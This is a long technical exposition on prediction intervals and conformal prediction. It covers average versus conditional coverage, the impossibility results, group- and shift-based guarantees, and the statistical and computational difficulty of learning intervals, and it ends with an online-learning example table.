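A report on an interval predictor should start by stating the target coverage and which interval the method aims for, because readers need both to interpret the interval score. It should give the measured coverage, the number of test cases and a standard error, which should be computed over groups if the cases come in groups. When the method uses a calibration set or data are scarce, the spread over repeated random splits is more informative than the result from one split.

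Evaluations should report average width, in the units of the outcome, alongside coverage, and any claim that one method gives narrower intervals should be based on a comparison at equal coverage. They should also report the interval score, preferably as a difference between methods on the same test cases. A method that aims for the shortest interval should be judged by its width at verified coverage, and the interval score is useful mainly for checking how far outcomes fall outside the interval when it misses. A combined measure such as the CWC does little harm as an extra column if coverage and width are also shown.

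The study of Westminster dwellings comes close to this standard. It reports coverage, width and interval score at both 90% and 95%. It also specifies its subgroups in advance, by property type, construction age and main fuel, and reports only those with at least 100 dwellings from at least 50 building groups. This makes it harder to pick out flattering or alarming subgroups, but coverage measured on small groups is still noisy. If 20 independent groups of 100 cases each all have a true coverage of 90%, the worst group will typically show about 84%.

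## Whether coverage must hold for each kind of case or only on average

A group's measured coverage can be low by chance if the test set contains few of its cases, but some groups have low coverage that more test data would confirm. A predictor that covers exactly 90% of all outcomes can still have such groups, because average coverage doesn't require misses to be spread evenly across groups. Researchers disagree about whether this is acceptable and about what a method could guarantee instead.

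### Three predictors with the same average coverage

In the two-group example, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, all three predictors in the table cover 90% of outcomes on average, but they spread their misses differently between the groups. The fixed-width predictor gives everyone the same interval, as split conformal prediction does with absolute errors. The equal-coverage predictor covers 90% of each group. The narrowest predictor has the smallest mean width that reaches 90% coverage overall.

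| Predictor | Quiet group | Noisy group | Mean width | Coverage, quiet | Coverage, noisy | Share of misses in the noisy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 7.69 | almost 100% | 80% | almost 100% |
| Equal coverage | ±1.645 | ±4.93 | 6.58 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Narrowest | ±2.04 | ±4.22 | 6.27 | 96% | 84% | 80% |

Starting from intervals with equal coverage, the modeller can reduce the mean width and keep 90% average coverage by moving width from the noisy group to the quiet one. The density of outcomes is 0.103 at ±1.645 in the quiet group and 0.034 at ±4.93 in the noisy group. A little extra width therefore captures three times as many outcomes in the quiet group. If the modeller takes 0.1 off each end of the noisy group's intervals and adds it to the quiet group's, the mean width is still 6.58, but coverage rises to 91.9% in the quiet group and falls only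 to 89.3% in the noisy one. Average coverage is now 90.6%, so the modeller can trim all the intervals and still have 90%.

Moving width in this way helps until the densities at the end points are equal. If the intervals are ±a and ±b, that happens when

a²/2 = b²/18 + ln 3

With 90% average coverage required, this gives a = 2.04 and b = 4.22, where both densities are 0.049. The intervals are on average 5% narrower than those with equal coverage, but the noisy group's miss rate rises from 10% to 16%. Minimising average width moves misses towards the cases where extra width adds the least coverage, which here are the noisy ones.

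The effect can be much stronger. Suppose that 95% of cases are quiet, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 5% are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10. The narrowest predictor gives the quiet cases ±1.94, which covers 94.7% of them and so 90% of all cases, and gives the noisy cases intervals of zero width. The noisy group's density peaks at 0.040, below the 0.061 at the ends of the quiet intervals, so moving width from the quiet group to the noisy group would reduce overall coverage at the same mean width. The mean width is 3.68, compared with 4.77 for equal coverage in both groups, but the least predictable cases get intervals that look like perfectly confident forecasts.

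Rosenfeld and colleagues, who fix a budget for the average width, acknowledge this problem and describe their approach as "sacrificing" some cases for the sake of others. They say that a small interval can mean either very high confidence or very low confidence, where using more of the budget was not worthwhile. The loss they use in practice is less drastic than the count of misses it replaces, because it also penalises the distance of each miss. For future work, they suggest reporting each interval with an estimated probability that it contains the outcome. That would remove the ambiguity, but a reliable estimate for each case would require knowing conditional coverage, which is hard to determine.

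### Two uses of an interval

Average coverage is attractive mainly because it is easy to check. A thousand independent test cases are enough to measure it closely, however complicated the inputs are. Nobody can check coverage for one exact combination of age, symptoms and test results this way, because that combination usually occurs only once, so its measured coverage is either 0% or 100%. Average coverage is also simple to achieve, since it takes one calibration set and one cutoff.

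Average coverage is also the right quantity for some users. A retailer that stocks thousands of products bears the cost of every miss, so a hit on raincoats can reasonably offset a miss on umbrellas. Requiring 90% coverage for the least predictable products might mean wide intervals and full warehouses. Rosenfeld and colleagues make a similar argument when they call a requirement on every input overly demanding.

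The argument fails when the user acts on only some of the cases. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give the example of intervals for how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target. These can have 90% average coverage and still understate the uncertainty for the most promising compounds. If a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds and synthesises the best 100, 90% coverage allows 1,000 misses, which could include all 100. The paper also mentions legally protected groups, such as those defined by race, gender or age.

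Patients are in a worse position than the laboratory because each has only one case, which is why Barber and colleagues consider average coverage insufficient. A hospital that plans its beds from the same intervals might be content with the average. The right standard therefore depends on who bears the consequences when an interval misses, and it can't be determined from the data.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

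Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no practical method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that guarantees this conditional coverage for every possible distribution has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that does not repeat. An input repeats if its exact value has a positive probability of occurring, as with a blood group but not a precise body weight.

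A short proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues starts with any ordinary distribution of patients, an exact input x, and an absurd outcome, such as a fall in blood pressure of 500 millimetres of mercury. It then changes the distribution slightly, so that one patient in ten million has exactly the input x and every such patient's blood pressure falls by 500. The method is guaranteed to have 90% coverage at every input under every distribution, including this one, so its interval at x must contain 500 for at least 90% of the training sets that the altered distribution could produce.

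But a training set of 1,000 patients has at most a one in 10,000 chance of containing one of these strange patients. Without one, it looks exactly like a sample from the ordinary distribution, so the method has to return the same interval as it would for ordinary data. The interval at x therefore contains 500 at least 89.99% of the time with ordinary data too. Making the strange patients rarer brings this figure as close to 90% as one likes. The same argument works for any other number, such as 5,000 or minus a million.

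If a random interval contains each possible number with probability at least 90%, it must be infinitely long with probability at least 90%. On average, the interval leaves out at most 10% of the range between 0 and any large number M. An interval no longer than 1,000 leaves out at least M − 1,000, which is nearly the whole range when M is huge, so intervals that short can occur at most about 10% of the time. The same argument works for any other finite length. A method that produces such intervals therefore does no better than one that ignores the data and returns the whole number line nine times in ten and nothing otherwise.

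Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this is true for every distribution with non-repeating inputs, including well-behaved ones. A method that guarantees coverage at every input can't give sensible intervals on smooth data and enormous ones only on data with spikes, because a finite sample can't show that there are no spikes.

The theorem says much less about users who are willing to assume something. Few doctors believe that the response to a drug jumps at one exact body weight. If outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, similar patients are informative about each other, and conditional coverage can approach its target as the data grow. How fast depends on the number of inputs. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, for instance, bounds the error in conditional coverage for a class of forecasting models, and one term of *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026)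 shrinks in proportion to

n^(−ζ/(2ζ + d))

where n is the amount of calibration data, d is the number of inputs and ζ describes how smooth the relationship is. With ζ = 1 and a single input, halving this term takes 8 times as much data. With ten inputs it takes about 4,000 times as much. Smoothness therefore offers a real way round the theorem for problems with a few inputs, and much less for the large tables on which people usually train machine learning models.

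### Every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, which is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the group is defined. This might suit a clinic that would accept poor intervals for a few unusual patients as long as no sizeable group gets them.

A crude way to guarantee 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population is to raise the average coverage to 1 − αδ. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the intervals must cover 99% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in the same tenth of the population, that tenth still has 90% coverage. With normal noise, the intervals widen from ±1.645 to ±2.58 standard deviations, or by 57%. Protecting groups as small as 1% of the population requires 99.9% average coverage and intervals twice as wide as the 90% ones.

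Their main theorem shows that, when inputs don't repeat, no method that gives this guarantee for every distribution can do essentially better. This is because the guarantee must hold however one defines the group. Suppose a population has a million patients, all with different inputs. The 100,000 whose outcomes are furthest from their forecasts also form a group, because someone could define it by listing their inputs. The method has to cover 90% of these patients, so it can miss only 10,000 of them, or 1% of the population. The method can't identify these patients in advance, so it must give everyone wide intervals.

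No real clinic would care about a group whose members have nothing in common except a surprising outcome. The theorem is therefore a reason to say in advance which groups matter, rather than to give up on coverage within groups.

### Groups chosen in advance

If the groups don't overlap, the modeller can run split conformal prediction separately in each one, using only that group's calibration scores. In the two-group example with absolute errors, the cutoffs are 1.645 and 4.93, which give the ideal intervals. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each group then has at least 90% coverage if the cases are exchangeable. When inputs take only a few values, each value can be its own group, which is why the impossibility theorem does not apply to the two-group example.

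Guaranteeing coverage for each group takes more calibration data than guaranteeing it on average. If a modeller divides 1,000 calibration cases equally among 50 groups, each group has only 20, so its actual coverage depends far more on which cases happen to be in the calibration set than the coverage of the whole population does. Groups with very few calibration cases get infinite intervals.

Real groups also overlap, since a patient can be under 25, female and diabetic. Barber and colleagues' method computes a cutoff for each chosen group that contains the patient and uses the largest. This ensures coverage in every chosen group, but the intervals can be wider than necessary. In the two-group example, suppose the chosen groups are the quiet cases, the noisy cases and everybody. Quiet cases then get the cutoff for everybody, 3.85, instead of their own, 1.645, while noisy cases keep their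 own, 4.93. The mean width is 8.78, a third wider than necessary, and nearly every quiet case is covered.

How much protection is possible depends on how flexible the collection of chosen groups is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide in every possible way. If almost every set of 2n + 2 cases can be divided like this, where n is the number of past cases, the guarantee requires intervals as wide as protecting every group would. Barber and colleagues prove this for a slightly stronger guarantee, which covers all exchangeable data. If the dimension is small relative to δn, the intervals they construct come close to the best that their construction allows.

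Gibbs and colleagues deal with overlap more efficiently. The conformal cutoff q is a quantile of the calibration scores, so it is the single number with the lowest pinball loss on them. They replace this number with a function, q(x), that adds up one coefficient for each group x belongs to. Changing a group's coefficient moves the cutoff for all its members, and the loss is lowest when 90% of the group's scores lie below their cutoffs. This applies to every coefficient, so a single fit achieves 90% in all the groups, including those that overlap.

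Christopher Jung and colleagues had used ordinary quantile regression for this. But the fit adapts to the calibration scores it has seen, and Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that coverage can be far too low even with quite large samples. Their correction includes the new case in the fit, trying out possible values for its unknown score, in the manner of full conformal prediction. With G groups and n calibration cases, a group that makes up a share p of the population then has coverage between

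1 − α and 1 − α + G / ((n + 1)p)

With 1,000 calibration cases and ten groups, coverage is between 90% and 95% for a group that makes up a fifth of the population. For a group that makes up a twentieth, the upper limit is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out intervals that are much too wide. A randomised version of the method has exactly 90% coverage in every group, but the same patient could get a different interval if the modeller ran it again.

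### A family of shifts

Group coverage is a special case of a more general guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues observe that an interval predictor has exact conditional coverage if and only if

E[ f(X) × (hit − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f

where hit is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. A non-negative f works as a set of weights that makes some kinds of case more common than they are in the calibration data. The equation then requires 90% coverage in the reweighted population. Allowing only a constant f gives average coverage, and allowing every f gives the impossible guarantee. A modeller can choose a family of functions in between.

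In the two-group example, if the mix changes from half quiet and half noisy to 10% quiet and 90% noisy, the fixed-width intervals cover 82% of cases and the narrowest intervals 85%, while the equal-coverage intervals still cover 90%. This approach only requires the modeller to name a family of shifts that includes the new mix, and the guarantee then holds for every shift in the family. Reweighting the scores, as in the section on calibration, requires knowing the new mix itself.

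For families with finitely many coefficients, the guarantee is as exact as it is for groups. In one simulation with a single input, Gibbs and colleagues included five bell-shaped shifts, each concentrating the cases around a different input value. Their method had 90% coverage with no shift and under the two shifts they tested, while split conformal prediction did so only with no shift. Exact coverage is again impossible for very flexible families, so the method estimates how far its coverage will fall short under a given shift. In their example, the estimates matched the measured coverage.

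A modeller still has to know which shifts to expect. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) concedes that this method is inherently more powerful than its own, but objects that the right family of functions is typically unknown. Its tests used digitally corrupted photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras, and it was hard to say which family would describe either change, so the researchers used a generic one. The objection seems fair for images, but it has less force for a table with columns such as age and region, where people can often name the changes they worry about.

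### Repeated measurements

Some datasets have several outcomes for the same input, such as repeated blood pressure readings from one patient. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses these repeated outcomes to get a guarantee stronger than average coverage but weaker than conditional coverage. If an interval misses a patient's outcomes at rate m, it misses both of two independent readings from that patient with probability m². The data therefore give information about the average of m², even though they give little information about m for any one patient.

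Their method keeps the average of m² at or below α², which is 0.01 at a 90% target. In the two-group example, this average is 0.01 for the equal-coverage predictor, about 0.013 for the narrowest and 0.02 for the fixed-width one, so only the equal-coverage predictor meets the limit. All three have the same average coverage, but squaring m penalises an uneven spread of misses.

In simulations the miss rates were low across all inputs. The intervals became noticeably wider when the underlying model was poor, but only slightly wider when it was accurate. But the method can't be used on most datasets, because they have only one outcome per case.

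### Coverage given the reported interval

A patient often doesn't know which groups the modeller considered but does see the interval, and can reasonably ask whether 90% of all patients given that same interval had outcomes inside it. In the two-group example, the narrowest predictor fails this test, since its ±2.04 interval covers 96% of those who receive it and its ±4.22 interval covers 84%. The fixed-width predictor passes because everyone receives ±3.85, which covers 90% overall, even though it covers only 80% of the noisy group.

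Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PICPIs*, propose a related condition based on what the model reports. If p(x) is the model's point prediction, an interval I qualifies when

E[ Y | p(X) is in I ] is in I

For example, if a model gives some patients a risk between 20% and 30%, that interval meets the condition when between 20% and 30% of those patients have the disease. The condition restricts the mean outcome, not how many individual outcomes are in the interval. In the two-group example, where the point prediction is always 0, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 meets the condition because the mean is 0, even though the interval contains only about 5% of outcomes.

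These intervals are therefore closer to confidence intervals, and can also shrink as the data grow. When predictions are spread over the whole range, the widths fall roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), down to a floor that depends on the model's error. To ensure that an interval qualifies in the population as well as in the sample, the method requires the observed mean to be at least a certain distance from both ends. With 1,000 cases in the interval, 100 steps in the grid of possible end points and 95% confidence, that distance is about 0.22 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, so the interval would have to be at least 0.44 wide.

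The version that Yang and colleagues used in their experiments omits this margin and so loses the guarantee. In a simulation with 20 inputs and yes-or-no outcomes, its intervals were 0.11 wide on average and contained the true probability for 79% of cases. Split conformal intervals always contained it but were 0.87 wide. They have to be wide because they are meant to contain the outcome itself, which is 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues' method is useful to someone who needs to trust a predicted risk, but it doesn't replace a prediction interval for a single patient.

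### Subgroups in real data

The methods above guarantee coverage for chosen groups or shifts. Another approach builds better intervals without such a guarantee and measures how even their coverage is. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this in *PCS-UQ* on 17 regression datasets of 768 to 53,940 cases. They set a coverage target of 90% and used ten random splits of each dataset, with 80% of the cases for fitting and 20% for testing.

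PCS-UQ starts with eight kinds of model, from linear regression to neural networks, and keeps at most three that predict well on validation data. It refits these on 1,000 random resamples of the data and takes the spread of the forecasts as a rough interval. Like the spread of other ensembles, this interval is too narrow, so the method multiplies the distance from the median forecast to each limit by the same factor, chosen so that 90% of past cases fall inside their intervals. To compute the interval for a past case, it uses only models whose resample left that case out.

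Every method in the comparison reached 90% average coverage on every dataset, and PCS-UQ's intervals were over 20% narrower on average than those of the conformal methods. Agarwal and colleagues gave an advantage to split conformal prediction and to its studentized variant, which scales errors by their estimated size. For each, they reported results from the underlying model with the narrowest intervals on the test data, which a user could not have identified in advance.

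Agarwal and colleagues divided 13,932 house sales in Miami into two groups at a floor area of 2,850 square feet. Split conformal prediction and a majority vote among conformal intervals reached 90% coverage overall but fell short in the subgroup analysis. Studentized conformal prediction and PCS-UQ both reached the target, and PCS-UQ did so with narrower intervals. They report similar results on the other 16 datasets.

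Multiplying is probably an important part of the explanation. In the earlier example, quantile regression's intervals were 20% too narrow in both groups, and adding the same amount to each left their coverage uneven. Multiplying both by 1.25 would have given 90% coverage in each. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the multiplication in PCS-UQ with addition, subgroup coverage got worse. The advantage depends on the rough intervals having the right relative widths, since a common factor can't correct a model that gives equally wide intervals to groups with different amounts of noise.

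The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison left out conformalized quantile regression, which also clearly beat scaled errors in the tests by Romano and colleagues. It is unclear whether PCS-UQ would beat that method. PCS-UQ also needs thousands of model fits, while split conformal prediction needs one. Only a modified version of PCS-UQ has a proven coverage guarantee, and it holds only on average. For a group that is identified in advance and has a few hundred calibration cases, separate calibration is simpler and has a proven coverage guarantee for that group. PCS-UQ's results matter more for groups that were not identified in advance.

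## Why learning an interval differs from learning a point

PCS-UQ and split conformal prediction both start from ordinary point predictors and add the interval afterwards. This is convenient because machine learning has very good tools for learning point predictors. But those tools are designed to keep the average error small, while an interval needs coverage and a small width. This difference affects what can be learned from the data, how hard the computation is and how many cases are needed.

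### What one outcome reveals

Suppose a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 mmHg, and it falls by 9. The observed fall is the mean fall for similar patients plus noise. If m is that mean and σ² is the variance of the noise, a prediction f has an expected squared error of σ² + (f − m)². Because σ² is the same for every prediction, comparing two models on noisy outcomes gives, on average, the same ranking as comparing them on the true means, which we can't observe.

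A single outcome can't show how often an interval would cover the outcomes of similar cases. If a patient's outcome is 9, the intervals 4 to 20, 8 to 10 and −50 to 50 all contain it, but that doesn't show whether any of them would cover 50% or 99% of similar patients. Most exact inputs occur only once, so the learner has to pool cases with similar inputs. Point regression also pools cases, but it can work with fewer.

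The pinball loss reduces this difference, because it gives every case a loss whose expected value is smallest at the right quantile. But each case still provides little information about a limit in the tail. For an upper limit at the 95% quantile, every outcome below the limit pulls it down with the same small force, however far below it lies, and only one outcome in twenty pushes it up. With 100 cases from the quiet group of the two-group example, the standard error is 0.10 for the mean and 0.21 for the 95% quantile, so estimating the limit as precisely as the mean takes about 4.5 times as many cases. For the limits of a 99% interval, it takes about 24 times as many.

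### Two aims that tie the cases together

An interval learner has to balance coverage and width, because aiming for either alone leads to useless intervals. When the target is average coverage, this balance makes the best interval for one case depend on the other cases, which doesn't happen in point regression.

In the two-group example, the best point prediction for a quiet case is 0, however many noisy cases there are. The narrowest intervals with 90% average coverage are ±2.04 for quiet cases and ±4.22 for noisy ones when the groups are equally large. If noisy cases make up 90% of the population, the intervals widen to ±2.19 and ±4.82, even though neither group has changed, because there are fewer quiet cases to make up for the misses among the noisy ones. A learner that kept the old intervals would cover only 85% of the new population, while its point predictions would be as good as before.

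Requiring 90% coverage for every input removes the dependence between inputs, so quantile regression can treat each one separately, but the average width is larger.

### Training errors are too small

A straight line through two points fits both exactly. It can be used as a point predictor, though it may be a crude one. But its errors on those two points are zero, so an interval based on them has zero width. A neural network with more weights than training cases can also fit thousands of outcomes exactly, and such networks often predict new cases well. Intervals built from their training errors would still cover 0% of new continuous outcomes.

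Learning the limits directly doesn't remove the problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that a learner with a width budget and no restriction on how widths may vary would give each training case either just enough width to reach its outcome or no width at all.

Even with no inputs, an interval fitted to past outcomes tends to cover a smaller share of new ones. Suppose a learner sorts 20 past outcomes and returns the range from the second smallest to the second largest, which contains 18 of them, or 90%. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a new outcome is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 gaps between and beyond the past outcomes. Only 17 of those gaps lie inside the range, so its coverage averages 81%. With 100 past outcomes, a range that leaves out five at each end covers 88% on average. A learner that searches for the narrowest range holding 90% of the past outcomes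 will usually do worse, because it favors places where those outcomes happen to lie close together.

Overfitting makes a point predictor too high for some cases and too low for others, but it makes intervals too narrow on average. Because the errors in width don't cancel, held-out data matters more for intervals than for points.

### The best centre need not be the mean

Suppose a modeller extends an interval by the same margin on both sides of the mean. For the exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the margin must be 1.30 to cover 90% of outcomes, so the interval runs from −0.30 to 2.30. It is 2.61 wide, compared with 2.30 for the shortest interval with the same coverage, and the part below zero contains no outcomes. A modeller who knows that waiting times can't be negative can trim that part, but with other skewed outcomes the modeller may not know where the possible values end.

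At lower coverage the mean is an even worse centre. A 50% interval centred on it is 1.27 wide, while the shortest 50% interval runs from 0 to 0.69. The best centre is 1.15 at 90% coverage and 0.35 at 50%, so no single point predictor is the best centre at every coverage level.

Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, work out the best centre f(X) when every interval has the same width. The margin has to equal the 1 − α quantile of the absolute errors |Y − f(X)|, so the best f minimises this quantile. Least squares minimises the average squared error instead, which generally gives a different function. Le Bars and Humbert minimise a smoothed version of the quantile by gradient descent, then calibrate the margin on held-out data.

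One test of the new centre used artificial data in which the outcome was a linear function of three inputs plus noise, with 1,000 cases for learning and 1,000 for calibration. With normal noise, the new centre and the least-squares centre gave intervals of similar length. With three other kinds of noise, which were skewed or contained a few extreme values, the new centre gave shorter intervals.

They also tried robust regression, which reduces the influence of extreme outcomes, but it gave longer intervals under heavily skewed Pareto noise. The noise distribution starts at 1 and has a mean of 2 and a median of 1.41. Its shortest 90% interval is 2.16 wide, while a symmetric one has to be 2.32 wide if centred on the mean and 3.50 wide if centred on the median. Robust regression is often sensible for point prediction, but here it lengthens the interval by moving the centre towards the median,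 away from the long tail that the interval has to extend into.

An interval learner must also divide the misses between the two tails, a choice that point prediction doesn't involve. Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, calculates how much length an equal division adds when one tail is much heavier than the other. As α shrinks, the ratio of the equal-tailed interval's length to the shortest interval's length approaches 2^ξ, where ξ measures how heavy the dominant tail is. For the Pareto noise above, ξ is 0.5, so the equal-tailed interval is 59% longer than the shortest at 90% coverage, 46% longer at 99%, and at least 41% longer however high the coverage. For the exponential distribution, ξ is 0, and the excess length is roughly constant at high coverage, at about 0.69 times the mean. Relative to the shortest interval, this excess falls from 28%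 at 90% coverage to 10% at 99.9%. If both tails are equally heavy, the equal division is the best one.

A modeller can choose how to divide the allowed misses between the lower and upper limits by comparing fitted widths on data outside the calibration set. Calibrating each limit separately then keeps the coverage guarantee, but at a 90% target it needs at least 19 calibration cases for finite limits, instead of the 9 needed when both limits are calibrated together. Wang shows that when some groups have a long upper tail and others a long lower tail, no single division is efficient for both.

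### Counting misses is hard to compute

A computer can find the best linear point predictor under squared error by solving a system of linear equations. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the corresponding interval problem, finding the linear limits with the fewest misses under a cap on width, is NP-hard. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time as the instances grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

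The proof starts from a problem that is already known to be NP-hard. Given a system of linear equations that may contradict each other, find the largest number of them that can hold at once. For example:

z₁ + z₂ = 3, z₁ − z₂ = 1, z₁ = 2, z₂ = 2

The values z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 satisfy every equation except z₂ = 2, and nothing satisfies all four. The proof turns any such system into a dataset for the interval problem:

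1. Make each equation a case, with its coefficients as the inputs and its right-hand side as the outcome. The four equations become cases with inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outcomes 3, 1, 2 and 2.
2. Add dummy cases whose inputs and outcome are all zero, one more of them than there are equations. Here that means five.
3. Set the width budget to zero.

With a budget of zero, the lower and upper limits must be equal on every case, so both are the same linear function, w·x + c. This function returns c on the five dummy cases, so it hits all five if c = 0 and otherwise can hit at most the other four cases. The best predictor therefore has c = 0. It hits the case made from an equation exactly when w satisfies that equation, so the best w satisfies the most equations. Here that is w = (2, 1), which has one miss. A fast method for the interval problem would therefore also solve the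 equation problem quickly.

Since the budget is zero, every "interval" in this proof is a single point. The difficulty comes from counting misses, so a point predictor trained to be exactly right as often as possible would face it too. Regression avoids this difficulty by penalizing each error according to its size, as the pinball loss does for interval limits.

The slow part of learning an interval is choosing which cases to miss. There are about 17 trillion ways to leave out 10 cases from 100. When there are no inputs, sorting the outcomes reduces these to 11 candidates, because the shortest interval must contain 90 consecutive outcomes in sorted order. When the interval must contain every case, there is no such choice to make, so the interval predictor models of Campi and colleagues need only a linear programme.

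The same pattern holds for outcomes with many components. A computer can efficiently find the smallest ball that encloses every point, but finding the smallest ball that contains a given share of them is NP-hard. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that returns an ellipsoid instead. The ellipsoid's volume comes closer to that of the best ball than any efficient algorithm can guarantee if it has to return a ball, assuming, as most people do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

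### How much more data an interval needs

Computation aside, a learner needs enough data for coverage on the training cases to be close to true coverage for every pair of limits it might choose. More flexible limits need more data. The VC dimension again measures this flexibility, and here it is the largest number of cases on which the possible pairs of limits can produce every pattern of hits and misses.

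Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the dimension of the interval predictor using the more familiar VC dimension. Each function that the learner may use as a limit gives a yes-or-no rule for whether its value exceeds a threshold. If these rules have VC dimension k, the dimension of the interval predictor is at most 10k. For linear functions of 20 inputs, k is 21 and the bound is 210.

An outcome is a hit if it is above L and below U, so the patterns for L and U together determine the pattern of hits. If L and U each come from a class of VC dimension k, each can produce at most (em/k)^k patterns on m cases, where e is about 2.72, so the pair can produce at most (em/k)^(2k). Once m exceeds 10k, this is less than 2^m, the number of possible patterns, so the intervals have VC dimension at most 10k. The factor of ten is loose. With no inputs, for example, threshold rules have dimension 1 and intervals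 have dimension 2.

Chen and colleagues point to a technical gap in this result. A threshold rule compares every case with the same number, while a hit compares each case with its own outcome, and a class can be simple under one comparison and extremely flexible under the other. They cite a 1987 counterexample by Richard Dudley.

The bound can fail when the limits are increasing functions of a single input. An increasing function crosses any threshold at most once, so the threshold rules have dimension 1 and the bound for intervals would be 10. Suppose the outcome always equals the input. Let L(x) be the smallest training input that is at least x, and let U(x) be L(x) + 1. Both functions are increasing. On every training case, L equals the outcome, which counts as a hit. For a new input between two training inputs, L is above the outcome and the interval misses. Training coverage is 100%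 and true coverage is practically zero, however many training cases there are, so no finite bound can be right for this class. The bound does hold for linear limits, because treating the outcome as an extra input leaves their dimension at k.

Chen and colleagues use that stricter count, with the outcome as an extra input, to prove a guarantee for coverage and width together. Their learner looks for the narrowest pair of limits whose training coverage is at least 1 − α + t, where the margin t is of the order of √(complexity/n), n is the number of training cases, and the complexity is the stricter VC dimension. Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

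- true coverage is at least 1 − α, and
- the average width exceeds the smallest possible for that class by an amount of the order of √(complexity/n).

Quadrupling the data halves the excess width. The proof sets t larger than the biggest gap between training and true coverage for any pair of limits in the class, so every pair with training coverage of at least 1 − α + t has true coverage of at least 1 − α. Any pair with true coverage of 1 − α + 2t also meets that training requirement, so the learned intervals are no wider than the narrowest of those, apart from a small error in measuring width. The proof then bounds the extra width needed to raise coverage by 2t. For normal outcomes, going from 90% to 92% coverage takes 6.4% more width. It could take far more if outcomes were very sparse near the limits, so the theorem assumes that they have positive density there.

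A fitted linear regression approaches the true one at the same rate, √(complexity/n), so learning intervals takes only a constant factor more data. The extra data needed is modest at 90% coverage but less so at higher coverage. The theorem requires t to be at most α/4, and for 90% confidence this alone takes about 7,000 cases at a 90% target and about 700,000 at 99%. Bounds like this are usually very loose, and practical methods need far fewer cases. Higher coverage still takes more data, because an error of half a percentage point in coverage hardly matters when 10% of cases may fall outside their intervals but matters a lot when only 1% may.

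For neural networks, Chen and colleagues find that the number of cases needed grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. A small network with 10,000 weights and three layers would need tens of thousands of cases. Many networks have more weights than training cases, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for them, which is a good reason to calibrate them on held-out data.

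Le Bars and Humbert analyse a learner that calibrates, so errors in learning affect only the length of its intervals. Their bound on the excess length has a calibration part, which shrinks as the calibration set grows, and a learning part, which also depends on how many functions the learner could choose from. With a million candidate functions and 1,000 cases for each step, the learning part is about four times as large as the calibration part. They conclude that more cases should go to learning than to calibration, although many experiments split them equally.

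### Guarantees about length

These theorems compare the learner with the best interval in some class. *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no comparable guarantee is possible against the smallest set of any shape if it must hold for every distribution. For any method that guarantees 90% coverage under every distribution, there is a distribution for which its sets are, on average, at least as large as the smallest set containing 99.9% of outcomes. The same is true if 99.9% is replaced by any other percentage below 100%.

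An artificial example shows why. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into a million equal slots, and outcomes fall only in 1,000 of them, chosen at random and equally likely. The smallest set with 90% coverage consists of 900 slots and has a total length of 0.0009. A learner that has seen 20 outcomes knows at most 20 of the 1,000 slots, and a new outcome falls in one of these at most 2% of the time. Otherwise it could fall almost anywhere, so the learner has to cover about 90% of the whole range to reach 90% coverage, which is about a thousand times the length of the smallest set.

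The best single interval for this distribution is also about 0.9 long, so a learner compared only with other intervals does well. Gao and colleagues use this to recover a guarantee by restricting the sets to unions of at most k intervals. They find short unions on half of the data with an algorithm that adds one interval at a time, and calibrate on the other half. Coverage is at least 1 − α for every distribution. With high probability, the total length is also no more than that of the shortest union of k intervals with slightly higher coverage, and the difference in coverage shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). If the density of outcomes has at most k peaks, the shortest union of k intervals is as small as any set with the same coverage, so a single interval is enough when the density has one peak.

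*Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) restricts its prediction sets for a similar reason, since a learner free to choose any set can easily overfit a finite calibration sample. Each set consists of all outcomes whose conformal score is below a cutoff, which can vary with the input.

### Learning from a sequence

Length guarantees become much weaker when the data don't come from one population. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studies a learner that reports an interval each day and then sees that day's outcome, a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the shortest fixed interval that, in hindsight, misses at most a share α of all the outcomes.

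If the outcomes are exchangeable, the learner can produce intervals no longer than the best fixed one, apart from a small minimum length. Over T days, their coverage falls short of 1 − α by an amount of the order of √(log T / T), which is about what sampling error would cause anyway.

For arbitrary sequences, Srinivas gives an example with a 50% target. In the first half of the period, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, they either spread out to fill the range from 0 to 1, which makes the benchmark 0.01 long, or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001, which makes it 0.0001 long. The learner can't tell which will happen. The table shows the average length of the learner's intervals as a multiple of the benchmark's length.

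| What the learner covers | If outcomes spread out | If outcomes shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the first half, nothing later | 0.5 | 50 |
| Nothing in the first half, everything later | 50 | 0.5 |
| Half of the outcomes in each half | 25 | 25 |

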